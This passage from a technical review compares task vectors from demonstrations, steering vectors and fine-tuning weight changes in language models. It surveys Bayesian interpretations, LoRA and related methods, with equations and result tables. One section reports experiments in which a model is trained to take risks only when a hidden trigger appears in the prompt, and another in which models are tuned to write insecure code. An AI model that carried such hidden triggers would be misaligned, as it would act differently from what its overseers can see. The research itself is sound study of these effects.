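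After 20 demonstrations, the average weight on the right task was 0.94 to 0.96. The task vectors are themselves averages of states after 20 demonstrations, so new states of the same kind should have weights close to 1 whatever they encode, and the weights should not be read as 95% confidence.

The persona experiment has a similar problem at both ends. Yan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a list of first-person statements from one of three personas, followed by "Another statement about myself:". They measured the layer 6 state at the end of that line. The table shows the weights for lists of statements from the psychopathy persona.

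| Number of statements | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Interest in science | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.11 | −0.02 |
| Agreeableness | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| $R^2$ of the fit | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.72 |

The weights start at one third because the three prompts are identical when they contain no statements. They end near 1 because the persona vectors come from lists of 128 statements. When Yan and colleagues rebuilt a vector from two such lists and projected a third list onto it, the weight averaged 0.94, so 0.95 is about as high as the method can measure.

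Only the weights between the two endpoints are informative, and they seem to change slowly for a posterior. After 16 statements, the weight on psychopathy is only about three times the weight on an interest in science, although one would expect 16 statements to leave little doubt about which persona wrote them. The weight still rises from 0.73 to 0.95 between 64 and 128 statements. The weight may partly measure how closely the state resembles one at the end of a very long list.

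Yan and colleagues call this evidence qualitative because nobody knows the model's prior over personas or its exact posterior. They can check that the weight starts uninformative and moves towards the right persona, but not whether 0.60 is the correct value after 16 statements. They also didn't intervene on the persona vectors, so the experiment doesn't establish that later layers use the weights.

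In a sharper test, Yan and colleagues mixed psychopathy and science statements in lists of 32, varying the proportions. The weight on psychopathy followed its share of the statements almost linearly (correlation 0.985). They reasonably take this as a sign that the weights are graded. But a posterior over a single latent task would be far more lopsided than these weights. The same mismatch appeared in the small GPT-2 model of Xiong and colleagues, whose answers also followed the mixing proportions.

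Weights that match the shares could still be correct Bayesian inference if the model treats each statement as coming from its own persona and the hidden variable is the proportion in which the personas occur. But the latent task would then no longer be one persona per prompt, and the formula for $p(z \mid S)$ would have to change in the same way. A simpler explanation is that the state averages the content of the statements. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the persona weights were clearest after the first layer, and Yan and colleagues point out that one attention layer can compute such a pooled summary.

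### How single demonstrations combine

Function vectors seem to form in a similar way. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, examined the function vector of each prompt separately instead of averaging over many prompts. To find the contribution of one demonstration, they blocked the last token's attention to all the others and extracted the vector $v_i$ that remained. They then tested whether a weighted sum could reproduce the full vector:

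$$v_{\text{FV}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

Each position in the prompt had one weight, shared by all prompts in a batch. In Gemma-2-2B, with 3 to 10 demonstrations, the weighted sum had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the full vector and an $R^2$ of at least 0.875. The sum also recovered most of the full vector's effect on accuracy when inserted into prompts without demonstrations.

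A head's sum over demonstrations resembles the sum of evidence in the Bayesian formula, but it is an average, because attention weights add up to 1 over the whole prompt. If ten demonstrations all contribute the same vector, their average is that vector, not ten times it. The output can still grow with the number of demonstrations if they take attention away from other tokens. For example, if the rest of the prompt receives as much attention as four demonstrations, then 4, 16 and 64 demonstrations would receive 50%, 80% and 94% of the total. This could explain the diminishing returns that Bigelow and colleagues observed, but that is a conjecture, and the growth would approach a limit, unlike that of $N^{1-\alpha}$.

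Bayes' rule also predicts that ambiguous demonstrations should have little effect. The pair "cut → cut" fits both giving the past tense and copying the word, so it barely changes the odds between those tasks. Wang and colleagues tested prompts in which about two thirds of the demonstrations were ambiguous. In a past-tense task with ten demonstrations, three of them unambiguous, those three received 32% of the function-vector heads' attention on demonstrations when the demonstrations could not attend to one another, and 61% when they could.

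This fits the idea that the vector reflects evidence about the task, although the mechanism differs somewhat from the simple formula. The formula assumes that demonstrations are independent given the task, so each adds a fixed amount of log-likelihood regardless of the others, whereas in the language model a demonstration's contribution depends on its neighbours. Wang and colleagues traced most of the improvement in the vector to changes in where the heads attend. Changes in the information the heads collect had smaller and less consistent effects.

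When a prompt mixes whole tasks, the vector lies between the vectors of the separate tasks. Xiong and colleagues extracted activation task vectors from Llama-3 8B on prompts that mixed translation of numbers into French, German and Italian, or copying and addition. In a two-dimensional projection, vectors from equal mixtures of three tasks lay near the middle of the single-task vectors, and vectors from mixtures of two tasks lay roughly on the line between the vectors for those two tasks. They chose the projection to separate the tasks, so it can't show other ways the mixed vectors differ.

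Xiong and colleagues then tested whether mixing two tasks' vectors has the same effect as mixing their demonstrations in a prompt. They inserted the combined vector $\lambda V_1 + (1-\lambda)V_2$ into prompts with no demonstrations. The model gave substantial probability to both tasks' answers, but it also gave more probability than usual to irrelevant answers, and the relation between $\lambda$ and the answer probabilities was less linear than with mixed demonstrations. They conclude that mixing vectors is enough to produce answers to two tasks at once, but doesn't fully explain how the model does this from a prompt.

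They also found that, among Qwen-1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the larger models' answer probabilities were closer to each task's share of the demonstrations. This also fits a belief about proportions better than a belief about a single task.

### Two scales for one belief

Yan and colleagues describe the state as linear in the probability of each task, while Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as linear in the log-odds. The scales differ most when the model is nearly certain. Moving from 0.95 to 0.99 raises the probability by only 0.04, but raises the log-odds by $\ln 99 - \ln 19 = 1.65$.

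Suppose adding a vector moves the belief from 0.95 to 0.99. The two accounts predict very different effects from adding the same vector to other states.

| Belief before | After, if the vector adds to the probability | After, if it adds to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.996 |

The value 1.02 isn't a probability, so the mixture-weight account cannot hold for arbitrary additions. Yan and colleagues avoided this problem in their small transformers by replacing the task part of the state with a chosen mixture instead of adding to it.

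The results are hard to reconcile by supposing that middle layers encode probabilities and late layers encode log-odds, even though Yan and colleagues' proof has a block that mixes probabilities, followed by one that takes logarithms. Bigelow and colleagues steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layer 12, and Yan and colleagues found that the persona weights also work there, reaching 0.925 after 128 statements. If that layer encodes probabilities and later layers take their logarithm, adding a fixed vector there should not change the log-odds by a fixed amount.

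A better explanation may be that the two experiments measure different things. The mixture weights describe states that ordinary prompts produce, and these stay close to the triangle between the task vectors. The steering experiment pushes a state somewhere else and measures how the answer changes. If the push is small, the output scores change roughly in proportion to the size of the push, and under softmax, differences between scores are log-odds. So almost any vector that affects the answer will change the log-odds linearly over some range, whether or not it encodes a belief.

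This explanation makes the S-shaped response to steering less surprising, but part of Bigelow and colleagues' result remains nontrivial. The same push can have different effects on different prompts, yet their equation requires its average effect to be about the same with no demonstrations as with 64. This requirement is the more interesting part of the fit, and a test with held-out numbers of demonstrations would examine it best.

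Existing data don't settle whether log-odds or probability is the right scale. Yan and colleagues repeated their persona experiment with five personas and Bigelow and colleagues' yes-or-no questions. In Llama, the weight on the right persona rose from 0.20 to about 0.70, and its correlation with the log-odds of the persona's answer was 0.92. In Qwen, the correlation was 0.97. But the weight might correlate just as well with the probability, because the weight and the log-odds both rise with the number of demonstrations.

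Xiong and colleagues' artificial mixtures could be more informative. Suppose each task's own vector gives odds of 99 to 1 in favour of its answer over the other task's. With $\lambda = 0.75$, the first task's answer should have a probability of about 0.75 if the code is linear in probability, and 0.91 if it is linear in log-odds. The curves they measured were less linear than those from mixed prompts, which is some evidence for log-odds, but the irrelevant answers make the comparison uncertain. A cleaner experiment would add the same vector at the same layer to prompts where the model initially gives the task's answer a probability of 0.05, 0.50 or 0.95, and compare the changes with the table above.

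### Whether the belief is Bayesian

Both methods presuppose that the model has something like a coherent belief. The violations of the martingale property that Falck and colleagues reported in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) count against this. For a belief about the task, the property is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,p(z \mid S, s_{n+1}) \,\big|\, S\,\big] = p(z \mid S)$$

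where $s_{n+1}$ is a further demonstration drawn from the model's own predictions. A learner that violates it could become more confident just by reading its own guesses.

Bigelow and colleagues' equation does not satisfy the property either. Suppose, for illustration, that the belief in the persona is 0.90 and each new answer raises the log-odds by 1 if it matches the persona and lowers them by 1 if it doesn't. The belief then becomes 0.96 or 0.77. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the model gives the persona's answer with a probability equal to its belief, here 0.90. The average new belief is $0.90 \times 0.96 + 0.10 \times 0.77 = 0.94$, so the model would grow more confident without any outside evidence.

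The problem is equating the belief with the probability of the answer. The two are equal only if the persona always gives the matching answer and the alternative never does, and then a single demonstration would show which of them is correct. For an answer to move the log-odds by 1, the persona must give it about 73% of the time and the alternative about 27%. A model with a belief of 0.90 would then give the persona's answer with probability 0.68, and its average new belief would be 0.90, as Bayes' rule requires.

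The demonstrations in the persona experiments always match the persona, so they can't expose this inconsistency. Inserting a few contradictory answers would expose it, because the equation and a coherent Bayesian model with the same initial slope would then predict different answers.

Falck and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with the good fit, but it limits what we can conclude from the fit. The data support the existence of a quantity that accumulates evidence and shifts under steering, but they don't show that this quantity is a posterior.

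### Whether a good fit locates a variable

The fitted equation has only four parameters for a model with billions, so many internal mechanisms could produce the same curves. The model might keep one running total of the evidence for the persona. Or it might copy answers from similar questions in the prompt, while the steering vector changes the answer through a separate route. If both routes add to the same output scores, demonstrations and steering will look additive in log-odds even though they never affect a shared internal variable.

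Bigelow and colleagues found that steering worked best at a single layer in each model, such as layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, and had little effect at most others. This helps narrow down the location, but it shows where the model is sensitive to that vector, which may not be where it combines the evidence.

One exploratory result makes a common direction less likely. Bigelow and colleagues also extracted steering vectors from prompts with demonstrations before the question. Including even one demonstration noticeably changed the vector's direction. At equal length, these vectors also had weaker effects than the one extracted without demonstrations. If demonstrations and steering moved the state along a single belief direction, we would expect the vector's direction to be more stable. Bigelow and colleagues say the effect needs further study.

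In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) come closer to connecting behaviour with activations. They had a model read stories and asked it after each sentence to rate, from 0 to 10, how happy, sad or frightening the story was. They trained linear probes to predict these ratings from the activations on the story text, before any question appeared. The probes predicted the ratings well on new stories, and adding a vector for happiness shifted the ratings in the expected direction.

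A rating of how happy a story is differs from a probability that the task is antonyms, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the latent task, but the design could. An experimenter could fit a belief to the model's answers on one set of prompts and train a probe to predict that belief from the activations on another set. Moving the activations along the probe's direction by the amount that corresponds to, say, eight demonstrations should then change the answers as eight demonstrations do. Moving them back by the same amount on a prompt that contains eight demonstrations should cancel the demonstrations' effect. If the model still answered as the demonstrations suggest, it would have to be getting the task from something other than that direction.

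## Translating between changes in weights and vectors in activations

A weight task vector and an activation task vector have different numbers of entries, so researchers cannot measure the angle between them and can compare them only through their effects. They can compare how each vector changes the model's answers, or compute the shift that the weight change causes in the residual stream and compare that shift with the activation vector. Conversely, they can express the effect of a prompt as a change in the weights.

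### Arithmetic with fine-tuned weights

Ilharco and colleagues tried three operations on their weight task vectors $\tau$ (fine-tuned minus original weights):

- Adding the vectors of several tasks to the original weights, $\theta_{\text{pre}} + \lambda \sum_t \tau_t$, should give one model that does all the tasks.
- Negating a vector, $\theta_{\text{pre}} - \lambda\tau$, should make the model worse at the task.
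- Combining three vectors, $\tau_A + (\tau_B - \tau_C)$, should give a vector for a fourth task that is to $A$ as $B$ is to $C$.

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the edit. In CLIP, a model that matches images with text, adding the vectors of two image-classification tasks gave a single model with 98.9% of the accuracy of the separately fine-tuned models, on average over pairs. With eight tasks, the figure was 91.2%. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on toxic comments and subtracting the resulting vector from the original model cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%.

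The third operation can help when a task has no labelled data. Suppose only Amazon reviews have sentiment labels, but unlabelled text is available from both Amazon and Yelp. Subtracting the Amazon-text vector from the Yelp-text vector and adding the result to the Amazon-sentiment vector gives a vector for Yelp sentiment. This vector worked nearly as well as fine-tuning on labelled Yelp reviews. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) states the same recipe for analogies in general. The recipe has the same form as Todd and colleagues' composed function vector for the capital of the last country in a list.

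Subtracting a weight vector does not always remove only the ability it is named after. In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) subtracted such vectors from three medical language models. Average accuracy on ten medical datasets fell from 72.4% to 25.3% in a model based on Llama 3, but only from 80.2% to 74.4% in one based on Qwen2.5 and from 79.3% to 78.9% in one based on Phi-3.5. On two of the datasets, the Llama model scored around 10%, worse than guessing among four options. It had probably stopped answering in the required form, so the fall is weak evidence of how much medical knowledge the vector contained.

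### When the arithmetic works

Near-orthogonality can't fully explain why adding the vectors of different tasks works, although it is a common explanation. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes addition as relying on roughly orthogonal subspaces for different tasks. In the function $(w_1 + w_2)x$, changes in $w_1$ and $w_2$ are orthogonal, but both change the output for every nonzero $x$. Unrelated vectors with this many dimensions are also nearly orthogonal anyway.

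Another explanation is that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the model's outputs $f$ respond linearly:

$$f(x; \theta_{\text{pre}} + \tau) \approx f(x; \theta_{\text{pre}}) + \tau^\top \nabla_\theta f(x; \theta_{\text{pre}})$$

If this were exact, the effects of two weight vectors would add up. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested this by adding the vectors of eight tasks to CLIP models and then to linear approximations of the same models. In the smallest model, average accuracy rose from 48.4% to 71.4%, but its linear approximation reached only 57.1%. The linear part therefore accounts for a little over a third of the gain in the smallest model and about half in the largest.

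Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that the arithmetic needs a different property, which they call weight disentanglement. Each task $t$ has its own set of inputs $\mathcal{D}_t$, and these sets do not overlap. The weights are disentangled if adding a task's vector changes the outputs only for that task's inputs:

$$f\Big(x; \theta_{\text{pre}} + \sum_t \alpha_t \tau_t\Big) = \begin{cases} f(x; \theta_{\text{pre}} + \alpha_t \tau_t) & \text{if } x \in \mathcal{D}_t \\ f(x; \theta_{\text{pre}}) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to no task} \end{cases}$$

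CLIP roughly had this property for small multiples of the vectors, but the errors grew once the multiples exceeded 1. Randomly initialised models did not have it, so it seems to come from pretraining.

The condition holds for photographs of cars and images of digits, which don't overlap. It doesn't hold for antonyms, synonyms and French translation, because "clean" is a valid input for all three. If someone added the antonym and French weight vectors to one model, the theory would not predict whether the model would output "dirty" or "propre" for "clean". A latent task has to determine which of these outputs the model gives, so the success of task arithmetic on separate inputs is little evidence about latent tasks.

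### The shift that a weight change causes

For a single linear layer, the translation from weights to activations is exact. If the layer multiplies a state $h$ by a matrix $W$, changing the weights by $\Delta W$ gives

$$(W + \Delta W)h = Wh + \Delta W\,h$$

The shift $\Delta W\,h$ depends on $h$, so one weight change normally causes a different shift for every input and every token.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most common form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, restricts these shifts. It freezes $W$ and trains only a product of two thin matrices, $\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$, where $\alpha$ is a fixed scale and the rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a rank-1 adapter trains 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. At rank 1, $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ is a single row $a^\top$, so the shift is $\alpha\,(a^\top h)\,b$.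 This shift always lies along $b$, and only its size and sign depend on the input.

For example, if $b = (0, 2)$, $a = (1, 0)$ and $\alpha = 1$, a state of $(1, 3)$ receives the shift $(0, 2)$, and a state of $(1.1, -1)$ receives $(0, 2.2)$. The adapter adds almost the same vector to states like these. But a state of $(-1, 2)$ receives the opposite shift, $(0, -2)$.

In most current language models, the MLP is more complicated. It computes $W_d\,m$ with $m = \phi(W_g h) \odot (W_u h)$, where $\phi$ is a nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, work out how small changes to its three matrices alter the output. To first order, the shift is

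$$(\Delta W_d)\,m + W_d\Big[\phi'(W_g h) \odot (W_u h) \odot (\Delta W_g\,h) + \phi(W_g h) \odot (\Delta W_u\,h)\Big]$$

Every term depends on $h$. Adding a vector to the MLP's input instead of changing its weights gives an expression like the part in square brackets, but with no counterpart to $(\Delta W_d)\,m$. Adding a vector to the MLP's output can supply that term. Later layers then transform the shift again, so its effect at the end of the network is linear only for small changes. The CLIP results suggest that fine-tuning can go well beyond that range.

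A constant vector is much easier to turn into a weight change. *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that adding a vector $v$ after a layer is the same as adding $v$ to the layer's bias, the constant part of its output. Every fixed steering vector is therefore equivalent to a weight change, but the reverse is rarely true.

Adila and colleagues report steering methods that come within 0.2 to 0.9% of full fine-tuning's accuracy while training 0.04% as many parameters. Their method computes a new shift from each state, so these results don't show that fine-tuning amounts to adding a constant vector. The method also can't express everything that fine-tuning can. For example, suppose a block outputs $x + F(x)$, where $F(x)$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Fine-tuning the output weights of $F$ gives $x + \alpha F(x)$, while linear steering after the block gives $\beta(x + F(x))$. With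 $\alpha = 2$, the fine-tuned block turns 1 into 3 and leaves −1 unchanged. Steering would need $\beta = 1.5$ to match the first output and $\beta = 1$ to match the second, so no single $\beta$ matches both.

### Fine-tuning that acts like one vector

In theory, then, fine-tuning should rarely act like a constant vector, but *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels et al., 2025) found several tasks where it nearly does. In each task, the fine-tuning data depend on a hidden fact that is never stated. In one, the data give distances and directions between "City 12345" and other cities, and the fine-tuned model has to identify the city as Tokyo. In another, the data give inputs and outputs of a function, such as $3x + 2$, under a meaningless name, and the model has to describe the function. In a third, the model learns to choose the risky option in every scenario,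 or the safe one, and then has to describe its own attitude to risk.

They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with rank-64 LoRA, either on the MLPs of all layers or on the output matrix of one MLP. Training a single layer was often enough. On the functions and locations tasks, it worked better than training all layers. The all-layer adapters hardly generalised to the test questions, probably because they overfitted. The best layer was layer 22 for risk, layer 2 for $3x + 2$ and layer 15 for Tokyo.

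Wang and colleagues subtracted the MLP's output without the adapter from its output with it, at the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. They then compared the 40 difference vectors in pairs. In all three tasks, almost all of the 780 cosine similarities had absolute values close to 1. The rank-64 adapter could have used up to 64 directions, so this alignment came from training rather than from a limit on the adapter's rank. But the absolute value removes the sign and cosine similarity ignores length, so the measurement can't distinguish an adapter that adds the same vector at every token from one that pushes some tokens forwards and others backwards along one line.

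They therefore replaced the adapter with a fixed vector in that direction, scaled to the adapter's average effect. On the functions task, these vectors matched LoRA in early layers, although they varied more and generalised less well. Vectors trained from scratch did better, performing at least as well as the LoRA adapters on the test questions for all three tasks.

Even these constant vectors are added only at chosen tokens. Wang and colleagues added the risk vector just before the model's answer, and the function and location vectors only at the codename. Adding a vector for Tokyo to every token would presumably cause problems, so choosing where to add it partly substitutes for an input-dependent weight change.

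In the fourth task, the model must take risks if the prompt contains a trigger and play safe if it doesn't. Adding the same vector to the last token whether or not the trigger was present gave close to 100% accuracy on new examples of the same kind, even though the task seems to require a conditional change. The vector apparently changes what the last token attends to, so that it picks up information from the trigger when there is one. When the researchers restored the original attention queries at that token, the trigger stopped working. A constant vector at one layer can therefore cause different shifts in later layers, depending on the prompt. However, neither the vector nor LoRA produced a model that could report having a trigger, so this task doesn't show whether a vector can replace LoRA when LoRA generalises.

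Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already represents the hidden concept, and that fine-tuning finds a vector pointing to it. Some of the words closest to the safe model's vector support this, including "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages. The vectors for functions support it less, because training with different random seeds gave vectors that were dissimilar to one another and to the difference between the model's states on the real name and on the codename. Many different vectors evidently work, so a vector from fine-tuning and a vector from demonstrations may do the same thing even if they point in different directions.

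### Models that describe their own behaviour

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the risk experiment with other models and added two settings. In one, they fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and asked the model how secure its code was. In the other, they fine-tuned a model to get people to say a target word, "ring" or "spring", and asked it which word it wanted to hear. The table shows the share of answers that correctly described the trained behaviour.

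| Setting | LoRA, all layers | Rank-1 LoRA, one layer | Vector extracted from the rank-1 LoRA | Vector trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky decisions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insecure code | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Target word "ring" | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Target word "spring" | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The extracted vector is the main direction of the adapter's effects, as in the earlier study. Finding a single direction is expected here, because a rank-1 adapter on one output matrix can only add multiples of $b$. The fourth column tests only whether it matters that the multiple varies between inputs. This variation seems to matter a little for insecure code and hardly at all elsewhere. Full LoRA beats both vectors only in the word game, by 6 to 15 percentage points.

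Vectors for risk and for insecure code had similarities between −0.27 and 0.19. This is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated, given how much vectors differed between seeds in the study by Wang and colleagues. A transfer test gives stronger evidence. Vectors from one setting produced correct self-descriptions in the other only 10 to 22% of the time, so the models don't seem to have one general variable for describing themselves. The vectors may also have little to do with self-description. Many of the questions have one-word answers, such as "secure" or "insecure", and a general push towards insecurity would produce the correct answer.

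### Where a vector per layer falls short

Arithmetic word problems are a harder test because the model has to write out several steps. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained a constant vector at the end of each layer and left the original weights unchanged. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct final answers in a required format. For comparison, they trained rank-4 LoRA adapters and the full set of weights the same way. The table gives accuracy when training and test problems came from the same dataset, either GSM8K (school arithmetic) or MATH (competition problems).

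| Dataset and model | Original | Vectors | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3% | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 76.5% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.2% |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5% | 51.4% | 53.7% | 44.5% |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7% | 65.3% | 69.4% | 70.4% |
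| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 22.1% | 24.3% | 27.4% |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5% | 50.8% | 50.4% | 52.4% |

The vectors achieve most of the improvement in every row. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, they contain only about 43,000 trained numbers, so the model is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from scratch. The original score of 0.6% probably reflects answers in the wrong format more than an inability to calculate.

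In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the vectors fall 5 to 7 points short of full training, while LoRA falls only about one point short. A shift that depends on the input seems to help there, although LoRA also has more parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA closes well under half the gap on MATH, and in the Instruct version it does slightly worse than the vectors. These results don't quite support Sinii and colleagues' claim that LoRA always closes the remaining gap.

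These also differ from a single activation task vector because each layer has its own vector, and the model applies them at every token of a long answer. The results show that constant shifts can produce much of the effect of fine-tuning, but not that a single state in the residual stream contains that effect.

### From a prompt to a weight change

For the opposite translation, *Learning without training* derives an identity that turns the effect of demonstrations into a change in the weights. Consider one transformer block at the final arrow. Let $a$ be the output of its attention layer when the prompt contains only the query, and $a + \delta$ the output when the prompt also contains demonstrations. The first matrix of the MLP, $W$, receives this output. A changed matrix can make the MLP respond to the bare query as it would to the full prompt if

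$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = W(a + \delta), \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \Delta W\,a = W\delta$$

Many matrices satisfy this equation. The one with the smallest entries overall (the smallest sum of squares) is

$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2}$$

Multiplying the weight change $\Delta W = W\delta a^\top / \|a\|^2$ by $a$ gives $W\delta$, because $a^\top a = \|a\|^2$. $\Delta W$ is a column times a row, so it has rank 1, like the smallest LoRA adapter.

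In a real transformer, the attention output also bypasses the MLP through the residual stream, and that part would still lack $\delta$. Adding $\delta$ to the bias at the end of the block corrects this, and this second change is already a vector in activation space. Repeating the procedure layer by layer covers a whole network. In a ten-layer transformer, each block's output with the demonstrations matched its output with the changed weights to about $10^{-6}$.

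Later papers extend the result. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves an exact version for blocks like Gemma's, with rank-1 changes to $W_g$ and $W_u$, provided no entry of the MLP's output is zero. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) shows that every token position needs its own update.

### Two dimensions and three queries

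Suppose that $W$ doubles the second coordinate and leaves the first alone, and that the antonym demonstrations add $\delta = (1, 1)$ to the attention output whatever the query is. The shift that the MLP should receive is then always $W\delta = (1, 2)$. Let the attention output without demonstrations be $(1, 0)$ for the query "clean", $(0, 2)$ for "rise" and $(2, 2)$ for "dark" (all these numbers are invented). The formula gives

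$$\Delta W_{\text{clean}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W_{\text{rise}} = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two matrices differ even though the demonstrations and their effect on attention are identical. The table shows the results of applying both matrices to all three queries.

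| Query | Shift needed | Shift from $\Delta W_{\text{clean}}$ | Shift from the sum of both matrices | Shift from adding $(1, 2)$ to the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| rise | (1, 2) | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| dark | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | (3, 6) | (1, 2) |

The matrix for "clean" has no effect on "rise" and twice the needed effect on "dark". Adding the matrix for "rise" corrects the result for "rise" but makes the result for "dark" worse. The weight change is therefore not a task vector, because it encodes the query as well as what the demonstrations contribute.

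In this example, a constant bias works for every query only because $\delta$ is the same for all three. In a real model, the arrow's attention to the demonstrations depends on the query, so $\delta$ varies too. How much it varies has to be measured, but the identity holds regardless. It also holds for untrained models, for prompts that contain no task, and for recurrent layers in place of attention. Even a prompt that stated the answer would have its own weight change. The identity therefore can't show that a model infers a latent task or where it stores one.

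Linear attention is an exception. Its $\delta = \big(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\big)\,q$, where $q$ comes from the query and the vectors $k_i$ and $v_i$ come from the tokens of the demonstrations. The sum is the same for every query, so it contains everything the demonstrations contribute to that layer. But the sum is a matrix, and a single vector can replace it only if the matrix maps all relevant queries to about the same vector.

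### One weight change for all queries

Since the exact change differs for each query, researchers have looked for a fixed change that works approximately for all of them. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, run a model with and without an instruction on a set of example inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and record the difference $\delta_i$ in attention output for each. The constant vector with the smallest squared error is their mean, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \delta_i$. The function vector is a similar average, but over the outputs of a few chosen heads. For the matrix, Mazzawi and colleagues minimise

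$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \| M a_i - W\delta_i \|^2$$

over all matrices $M$, where $a_i$ is the attention output for $x_i$ without the instruction. They do this for every layer and build the changes into the model's weights.

In Gemma 3 1B, the fixed changes worked well on some tasks and poorly on others. Without any instruction, the changed model translated 92.7% of French words into English, compared with 97.4% for the original model with the instruction. For naming a country's capital, the figures were 47.6% and 79.0%. This shortfall is surprising because capitals were the best task for function vectors in GPT-J. The models and test queries differ, but Gemma may well have a suitable vector for capitals that this method doesn't find.

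The method can also store new facts. The model with changed weights correctly recalled 91% of the entries in an invented 32-entry dictionary, but accuracy dropped sharply when the questions used a different template. The fixed weight change had therefore encoded the wording of the examples as well as their content, much as function vectors encode the format of their prompts.

### Which translations hold

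| From | To | How well it holds |
|---|---|---|
| A constant vector | A change in a bias | Exact |
| A weight change in one linear layer | A shift in that layer's output | Exact, but different for each input |
| A weight change | A shift in later layers | Approximate, for small changes |
| Fine-tuning | A constant vector | Only on some tasks, such as risk preferences |
| A prompt | A weight change for one query | Exact |
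| A prompt | A weight change for all queries | Approximate, and poor on some tasks |

The exact translations hold for any model and any prompt, so they provide no evidence that fine-tuning and demonstrations change the same variable. The translation in the fourth row is more useful because it can fail, and it partly does in the word game and in Qwen2.5-Math. Where it holds, a single vector at one layer captures the effect of fine-tuning, and an experimenter can compare that vector with the one that demonstrations produce. Bigelow and colleagues' account of steering as a change of prior would then apply to fine-tuning too. Where it fails, the experimenter has to compare shifts input by input.

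## Testing whether fine-tuning and demonstrations change the same variable

An experimenter can give one copy of a model examples of a task as demonstrations in its prompt, and fine-tune another copy on the same examples so that it answers queries without demonstrations. If both copies rely on the same task variable, they should give similar answers, their residual streams should shift in similar directions, and a task vector extracted from one copy should work in the other. Similar answers are weak evidence of a shared variable. Exchanging vectors would be a much stronger test, but researchers have so far tried only parts of it.

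### Sixteen examples in the prompt or in the weights

Skianis and Likas compared answers and residual shifts in Qwen2.5-0.5B on six tasks: antonyms, capital cities, past tenses, translation into French, doubling a number and adding seven to it. Each task had 16 examples, another 30 items for choosing the training settings, and 114 to 190 test items. Every prompt put the query after "Input:" and the answer after "Output:". Without demonstrations or training, the model scored 0 to 3%, mostly because it copied the input.

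They trained the model in four ways: by changing all its weights, by LoRA, by a rank-1 change to one MLP matrix, and by context distillation. Context distillation trains the model to give, without demonstrations, the same answer probabilities that the original model gives with them. The table shows average accuracy over three random splits of the data.

| Task | Demonstrations | All weights | LoRA | Rank-1 change | Context distillation |
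|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 93.6% | 90.5% | 90.0% | 90.7% | 90.0% |
| Capital city | 97.0% | 88.6% | 88.0% | 87.4% | 88.3% |
| Past tense | 93.8% | 93.5% | 93.3% | 92.5% | 91.9% |
| English to French | 86.8% | 79.3% | 75.2% | 73.6% | 79.1% |
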